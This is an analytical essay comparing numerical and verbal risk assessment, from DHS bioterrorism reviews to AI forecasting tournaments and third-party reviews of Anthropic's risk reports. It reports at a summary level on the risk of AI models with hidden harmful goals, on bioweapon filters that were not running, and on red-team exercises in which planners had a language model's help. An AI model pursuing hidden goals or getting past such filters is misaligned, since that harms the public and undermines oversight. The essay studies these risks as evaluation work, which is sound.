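In 2004 a presidential directive ordered the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, to help set priorities for biodefence. DHS completed the first assessment, covering 28 disease agents, in 2006. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. Like a reactor study, it used an event tree, but the tree began with terrorists deciding to attack. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each of the terrorists' later choices, such as the target and the agent, and disease models estimated the casualties. DHS then ranked the agents by risk.

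Parnell and colleagues all sat on the committee that reviewed this work for the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if estimating the chance of an earthquake. The committee wanted the probability of each decision to be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised officials not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

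Parnell and colleagues also argue that multiplying many small probabilities makes any particular attack look negligible, as it would have for the attacks of 11 September 2001. This objection is weaker, because a thousand different attacks can each have a probability of 0.1% even if one of them is certain to happen. The low figure misleads only readers who mistake it for the risk of the whole tree.

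Replying to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its experts had considered terrorists' goals when they estimated probabilities. It accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said that error had not affected the results. It also pointed out that a simpler scoring method had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. Agreement between two of the department's own methods doesn't show that either was right, and if the simpler one gave most of the same priorities, the complex one may have added little.

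The department promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt the recommendations it found credible. Two years later, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called the response "incremental". The assessment still needed many more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of bioterrorism could support.

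The 2010 review examined six of the department's methods and found only those for natural disasters adequate for decisions. It found the others inadequate because nobody had tested whether they were valid. For terrorism, DHS commonly multiplied threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence. The reviewers accepted these three factors but rejected multiplying them, because an attacker's choices make them depend on one another. SaferAI's formula, which multiplies attackers, attempts, success rate and damage, has much the same form.

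Even flood risk involves some adaptation, since better levees encourage people to build behind them. But the river doesn't look for the lowest levee.

The DHS agency responsible for disaster grants had found a cruder way to rely less on guesses about attackers. The National Research Council reports that the agency cut the weight of threat in some of its formulas from 0.20 to 0.10. The agency used population as its main stand-in for risk. Population leaves out much of what makes a place vulnerable, but it stays the same when terrorists change their plans.

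### The dispute over fixed probabilities

In 2010 Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism, arguing that a probability is always conditional on what the analyst knows, whether the subject is a terrorist, a storm or a machine. Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that attackers act on what they know, which may include the analyst's estimates. Neither side was neutral, since DHS had asked Ezell to help poll experts about a committee's criticisms and Brown had sat on that committee.

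Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and attackers see the ranking. The attackers avoid the top two, because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two, because those seem unlikely to work. They choose the middle one, so the attacks ranked as most likely never happen. Other attackers might trust the ranking and choose the top attack, which would make even a random ranking come true.

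Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker's plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defenders can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both.

If the attackers choose the plan with the better odds, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives and defending against both saves 480,000. If they can instead find out beforehand whether B will work, and fall back on A when it won't, defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but defending against both saves 576,000, because it also covers the 12% chance that they turn to A and succeed. Defenders who assumed the first case would therefore make the worse choice in the second, even though their estimates of both plans were correct. The better choice saves only about 7%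 more lives, so the example shows that fixed probabilities can mislead defenders, but not that the harm is usually large.

Brown and Cox also suggest that well-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because they abandon plans that would fail. Attackers who can't check either plan always attack, and succeed 60% of the time. Those who can check both plans attack only 72% of the time, but always succeed. On these numbers, better information makes attackers more dangerous, because it raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%.

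Past success rates can mislead too, as another of their invented examples shows.

| | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

An analyst who had only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against A, because A looks more dangerous. It looks that way only because skilled attackers usually chose it. Both groups succeed about twice as often with B, so pushing skilled attackers towards B would nearly double their success rate. It is odd that skilled attackers would have chosen A so often if they knew this. But cybercrime records also mix skilled and unskilled attackers, so SaferAI's practice of modelling them separately is sensible.

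Ezell and a colleague answered in a short letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't allow for information they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about counterexamples, but showing that a method can fail does not show that its rivals lead to better real decisions, and neither side offered a test of whether they do.

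They also disagreed about whether experts can forecast conflict. Ezell cited a military early-warning project that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project in which simple models came close to this target by predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Such models miss every outbreak and end of a conflict, so high accuracy figures for rare events can be misleading. But Brown and Cox's claim that experts do slightly worse than random guessing is too sweeping, because the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments made only small errors.

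Experts could allow for adaptation by estimating the attack probabilities separately for each possible set of defences. As with Bayesian networks, the difficulty is the number of estimates, which doubles with each safeguard the defender could buy.

The Cato Institute's *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* argues that officials should treat terrorism much like other hazards and compare the cost per life saved. That is a reasonable test of spending, but the number of lives saved depends on which targets the attackers choose next.

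### Calculating the attacker's response

Some methods calculate what attackers will do instead of asking experts how likely each action is. In an attacker decision tree, analysts assign probabilities only to events outside the attacker's control, such as whether a plan works. Wherever the attacker has a choice, the calculation selects the option that best serves the attacker's goals.

Game-theoretic models also include the defender's choices. A simple one finds the attacker's best response to every possible allocation, then selects the allocation under which that response does the least damage. The 58/42 split between the bank and the retailer is the solution to a very small problem of this kind. Parnell and colleagues recommend adding a third stage, in which the defender responds to the attack with whatever the earlier spending bought.

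These models predict what attackers will do from assumptions about what they want and know, instead of guessing it directly. DHS objected that the committee's models assumed that terrorists always know which attack would do the most harm, although even the US government can't always predict that. A realistic model would need to represent what terrorists believe, and DHS said the data for this did not exist. The objection applies less to ransomware, because extortionists mostly want money and can learn which victims pay.

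Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. This avoids relying on one guess, but it can lead the defender to spend money protecting against attacks that nobody is planning.

Red-teaming, in which experts play the attackers and look for ways past the defences, requires no probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) discusses a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers planned a biological attack, some with a language model's help. The model made little difference, but today's models are far more capable, and the same teams might find better uses for them. A red team can discover a route that a risk model omits, but it can't determine how often real attackers will take that route. The National Research Council found that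 DHS ran red-team exercises but lacked a systematic way to feed the resulting ideas into its risk models.

### Insurance and the Carpenter proposal

Insurers have to price terrorism risk despite these difficulties. For hurricanes, they can estimate how often they strike from long records, multiply that frequency by the expected damage, and add their costs and a margin. Terrorism has a much shorter record, and the risk-modelling firm RMS told Congress that this was a common explanation for insurers' caution.

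The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 therefore limits what American insurers can lose. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and pay claims up to a deductible. In an extreme attack, the government pays most of the remaining losses and may recover the money later through surcharges on premiums, so the price of terrorism insurance is not a market estimate of the whole risk. Brown and Cox add that the guarantee gives owners less reason to protect their property, and weaker protection could attract attackers.

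*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes applying another part of this programme to severe AI risks. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. This data call was voluntary at first (Insurance Journal, 2016), but all except small insurers have had to take part since 2017. At least 90% respond. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

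The proposal is inexpensive, and writing the scenarios could reveal harms that nobody has modelled. But the insurers estimate only the loss from a given attack, not its likelihood. If they put the loss from an AI-enabled attack at $200 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year if the annual chance is 1 in 100, and $2 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Carpenter and his co-authors say that the discipline of underwriting would give less weight to implausible catastrophes, but the exercise can't do that without estimates of likelihood.

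*Dark Speculation*, which Carpenter also co-wrote, proposes filling this gap by having underwriters estimate probabilities too, independently of the people who write the scenarios. But the terrorism programme provides no evidence that underwriters would do this well, because they have not been asked to do it there. Cyber insurance gives some reason for doubt. In *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Graham Steele*, a US Treasury official warned that cyber loss models depend heavily on assumptions and may give divergent results for extreme events.

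The loss estimates could also be too low, because insurers report their own losses in the data call. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI. An insurer whose policies exclude AI harms could truthfully report zero losses from an AI catastrophe. A version for AI would have to cover damage to society as a whole, which insurers have less experience estimating.

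The exercise would be more useful for choosing safeguards if the Treasury asked for two estimates of each loss, one with a particular safeguard and one without. The difference would be what the safeguard is worth if that attack happens. The Treasury would also need scenarios in which attackers avoid the safeguard, or it would repeat the regulator's mistake with the bank.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would put the leading AI companies' own money at stake. To set premiums based on risk, the insurer would have to estimate probabilities as well as losses. It would soon learn from claims if its premiums for common harms such as fraud were too low. But it could collect premiums for decades against a catastrophe that might happen once a century without learning whether they were adequate.

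## AI forecasts checked against outcomes

Some numerical forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes. Nearly all are direct forecasts, not outputs of risk models. None of the studies asked a comparable group to judge the same questions in words, so the studies show how accurate the numerical forecasts were, but not whether qualitative assessors would have done better.

### The 2022 tournament

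In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172.

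Four of them were about AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
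| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these figures give Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But four questions are a small sample, and the errors are not independent, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have missed all four.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. A reader who assumed that forecasters underestimate new technology, and raised these forecasts to compensate, would have made them less accurate.

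Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

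The trend algorithm is a very crude quantitative model, and its success fits the older finding that formulas tend to match or beat experts. But it needs a series of past figures to extend, and no such series exists for engineered pandemics.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. FRI had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but a regulator who hears one forecaster put a risk at 1% and another at 10% can't choose between them by checking who predicted hydrogen prices more accurately. The next batch of questions closes in 2030 and may be more informative, since it will test forecasts made eight years ahead.

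### A warning sign that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, the kind of harm that safety frameworks single out. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

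The participants then estimated how the risk would change if AI had certain capabilities. In one scenario, an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.5%.

Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. Within months of the survey, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it.

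A little arithmetic shows how much depended on the timing. Suppose one expert gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test, believes that AI has a probability *p* of passing it in time, and puts the risk at *r* if it doesn't. Then

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *p* can be at most 20%. A consistent expert who learns that an AI system has passed should raise the estimate about fivefold. A group's medians don't have to satisfy this equation, but they suggest that the 0.3% estimate depended on a mistaken belief about AI progress.

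This supports splitting a forecast into parts, though it doesn't show that the 1.5% estimate is correct. FRI asked separately when AI would reach a capability and how dangerous that would be, so readers could see which answer was wrong and replace it. A single figure of 0.3% would have gone out of date without anyone noticing.

The study also came close to estimating how much safeguards reduce risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI. But a regulator who can adopt only one of them can't tell from the combined figure which to choose.

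### Forecasting a laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 to test how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers off.

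Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three, as did four of the 77 with it.

FRI had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares those predictions with the results.

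| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. At a 27% success rate with AI, about 21 of the 77 participants would have finished, but only four did. The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and made the worst predictions. One speculative explanation is that they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

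The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed, but the trial provides much weaker evidence about whether they were wrong about uplift. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes every ratio in the table. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

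Other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' two medians imply nearly the same ratio, although their absolute figures were the furthest from the actual results.

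Risk models typically multiply a baseline by an uplift factor. The virologists' answers would have given a model a reasonable uplift factor but a baseline more than four times too high, while the superforecasters' answers would have given it a good baseline but perhaps too high an uplift factor. A single accuracy score would not show which error a group had made.

The virology test and the trial suggest that forecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to match experts on a written test, but to help beginners in the lab more than it did. Participants who had o3, the model that matched the virologists, still mostly failed to assemble DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

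The AI models in the trial are now far out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Better-trained users might also get more from the same models. The forecasters expected only slow change, predicting that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a repeat trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their record on AI progress is a reason to suspect these figures are too low.

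### How little the outbreak estimates moved

The same 77 people had also estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Thirty left their estimates unchanged, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

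A small change is defensible because the trial tested beginners with 2025 models, while the question covers accidents, trained scientists and whatever AI exists in 2028. Still, the change from 0.3% to 0.2% is small compared with the initial spread of estimates, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed in the second survey, but participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have adjusted their estimates to match the group rather than in response to the evidence.

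The forecasters also estimated how a future trial would change their forecasts. If 25% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Developers could use such figures to decide in advance how to respond to a trial's results.

Forecasters may not follow through on statements like these. The earlier group of experts said the risk of an epidemic would be 1.5% once AI matched top virologists on the written test. AI had already done so when the second group gave its first estimate, yet that group's median was 0.3%. The groups had different members, and the definitions of the event differed slightly. The second group may have thought the test mattered less, or may not have considered it at all.

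### AI systems as forecasters

Human forecasts are slow and expensive. AI forecasters could estimate hundreds of harms every week, and FRI tests their accuracy on ForecastBench, a standing benchmark. Its *dataset* questions come from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and its *market* questions come from prediction platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in an earlier round superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

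The gap has probably closed since then. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the best system, Cassi's, was 0.41, which gives no good reason to think it was less accurate than superforecasters but doesn't prove it was equally accurate. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on today's questions.

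Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its objections are specific. It argues that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases, and that few resemble the new and poorly documented problems its clients ask about. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices the model was shown.

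A reanalysis by Dominus (2026) strengthens the copying objection. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse on market questions than the market price they had been given. None reliably beat that price, and neither did the superforecasters' median. Repeating the price would have outscored those 442, so scores on these questions provide little evidence of independent judgement in people or in AI.

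In a second comparison, the forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
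| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported in December that the latest difference between professionals and bots was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best bots, so adding forecasters helps only if they are good enough.

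In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open competition, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. But de Neufville, who works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, no longer thinks that such forecasters are far behind.

### AI estimates of catastrophe

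In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began using AI forecasters on the largest risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts from four leading models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives probabilities with a short explanation, and AIRO reports the median. These models forecast the risks directly, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts estimate separate inputs.

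FRI compares the results with those of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose human experts answered similar questions in May and June 2026. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Event | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
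| Any catastrophe, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any catastrophe, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The AI estimate for 2050 is three times the human one. But the four models' estimates range from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so the choice of model makes more difference than the choice between AI and people. Two of these models could have identical records on ordinary questions and still differ fivefold here, and catastrophe estimates can't be checked against outcomes as ordinary forecasts can.

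AIRO's forecasts also imply that the danger will grow quickly. The forecast is 0.01% for the next 12 months and 0.47% for the period to the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about 0.14% for each later year, fourteen times the first year's figure. Assuming faster improvement in AI capabilities than a model had forecast raised its estimate for 2030 by a factor of about 1.4.

### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over?

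FRI presents the ForecastBench results as a reason to take AIRO seriously. This is partly reasonable, because a forecaster who does badly on ordinary questions is unlikely to do well on strange ones. But the 2022 tournament found no relation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so evidence from human forecasters doesn't support treating short-term accuracy as proof that long-term risk forecasts are reliable.

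Good average calibration can also hide errors on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecast, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. For example, suppose a platform gives a 30% chance to equal numbers of two kinds of event. If one kind happens 10% of the time and the other 50%, the platform will look perfectly calibrated overall.

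Good forecasters seem to do badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI then solved one. Any estimate of catastrophic risk from AI depends partly on how fast AI improves, so the same weakness could affect AIRO and LEAP.

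Conditional forecasting, or predicting what will happen if somebody takes a certain action, is the skill that matters most for choosing safeguards. When FRI tested this about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI has improved since then but remains behind the best superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead people to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose AI models are equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Strict filters halve the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 4% to 2% with dangerous models and from 0.2% to 0.1% with safe ones. Developers adopt the filters 90% of the time if their models are dangerous and 10% of the time if they are safe.

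A perfect forecaster would then give a 1.8% chance of catastrophe if developers adopt the filters and 0.6% if they don't. The filters appear to triple the risk because developers mostly use them when the danger is high. A regulator needs to know the filters' causal effect, which is how the risk would change if only the filters were different.

FRI is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay the game from a saved position after changing a single thing, which lets them observe what the change caused. Poor forecasts in the game would be a clear reason to doubt causal forecasts about AI policy, although good ones would not guarantee success there.

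### Verbal judgements that reviewers checked later

Researchers have rarely gone back to check qualitative assessments of AI risk. The best record so far concerns Anthropic, whose reports rate several catastrophic risks in words. Such ratings are hard to score. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden harmful goals that affect their behaviour in most situations. It bases this conclusion on four arguments, rating such goals "unlikely" on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

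Suppose that "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each argument starts from even odds. If the four arguments use independent evidence, their odds multiply, and the combined probability is about 2%. If they all rely on the same evidence, it stays near 20%. Both results fit the four supporting ratings, but most people would use "very unlikely" only for the 2%. Anthropic's wording doesn't show how much independence it assumed.

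One of Anthropic's earlier ratings was wrong because of a factual error. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic did not know this when it assessed the risk in February, and in August it revised that assessment for the worse. A quantitative model would probably have made the same mistake, because its builders would have entered a success rate for filters they believed were on. But they could then have changed that one number and recalculated the total.

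Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It is unclear whether this corrected the February judgement or reflected newer, more capable models. It is also impossible to tell from these ratings whether the estimated risk rose by half or tenfold.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was "very low". METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Someone who checked only the outcome would have counted this assessment as a success and missed its weak reasoning.

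The public August report stated more precisely that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation of the research is plausibly the cause.

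In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had read the private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

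The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers would have learned much more from a statement such as "we think there is a 40% chance that we have passed a factor of two" than from "not yet", and the company could have published it without revealing any training secrets.

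METR's reviews are expert judgements, so they can't show whether Anthropic's ratings were right in the way a trial result shows whether a forecast was right. Outsiders can't fully check the reviews either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

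Numerical forecasts were not obviously better than qualitative assessment on the acceleration of AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Anthropic's assessment, "not yet by a factor of 2", was closer to METR's estimate, but Anthropic was describing its own research using internal data, while Greenblatt was making a prediction from outside the company.

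## How predictions of rare AI harms can be tested

The forecasts that matter most to AI developers concern very rare events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain skills. If two assessors disagree about which figure fits the world as it is now, waiting to see what happens is unlikely to settle the question in their lifetimes.

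### Why waiting does not settle it

A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower figure and 98.5% under the higher one. Each quiet year therefore shifts the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. To favour it by 20 to 1, the assessors need *n* quiet years, where

(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ = 20

This gives *n* ≈ 247. An epidemic is five times as likely under the higher figure, so a single epidemic favours that figure by 5 to 1 and offsets the evidence from about 133 years without one. Even if 0.3% is correct, there is a 52% chance of at least one epidemic in 247 years.

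The table shows where the assessors would stand after a century.

| Epidemics in 100 years | Evidence favours | Brier score of 0.3% | Brier score of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3%, by 3.4 to 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00023 |
| One | 1.5%, by 1.5 to 1 | 0.00995 | 0.00993 |
| Two | 1.5%, by 7.6 to 1 | 0.01989 | 0.01963 |

The Brier scores barely differ because they depend on absolute differences, and the two forecasts are only 1.2 percentage points apart, although one is five times the other. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, on average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true risk is 0.3%, an assessor who calls the epidemic impossible will therefore tend to outscore one who says 1.5%, though anyone who believed the first assessor would spend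 nothing on prevention.

*The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score doesn't reliably identify the better of two forecasts. The usual alternative is the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs. Switching to it would not shorten the wait, because when two people repeat the same forecasts every year, both scores depend only on how many events occur. A forecast of 0.3% beats one of 1.5% on the Brier score if epidemics happen in fewer than 0.9% of years, and on the logarithmic score if they happen in fewer than about 0.75%.

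The assessors could get results sooner by making more forecasts each year. Twenty-five unrelated harms with the same pair of probabilities would provide 247 results within ten years. But AI harms are related, since faster AI progress would make many of them more likely at once. Predictions of common events are much easier to test. If two analysts disagree about whether 0.3% or 1.5% of ransomware attempts succeed, 247 failures in a row would favor 0.3% by the same 20 to 1. Fifty criminal groups making 200 attempts a year each would make 247 attempts in about nine days.

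### Obstacles that more time would not remove

Successful safeguards prevent the events that would test a forecast. Suppose the 1.5% estimate persuades a government to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and decades pass without an epidemic. Perhaps the risk was 1.5% and screening cut it to 0.3%, or perhaps it was 0.3% all along and screening did nothing. The risk after screening begins is 0.3% in both cases, so waiting longer can't show which explanation is right. Forecasters can give a separate probability for each set of safeguards, but events will test only the forecast for the set that the government adopts.

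It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed to an incident. Jackson and colleagues report that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role even when other sources confirm it. A risk model might predict $80 million of damage without AI and $100 million more because of it. If the actual damage totals $180 million, the model looks right, even though AI may have caused only $30 million of it.

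Researchers can measure the no-AI part of such a comparison by studying people who work without AI, but such people are getting harder to find. In early 2025 METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers take 19% longer to finish their tasks. In August it began a larger experiment, which eventually covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks and randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each task. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of their no-AI tasks.

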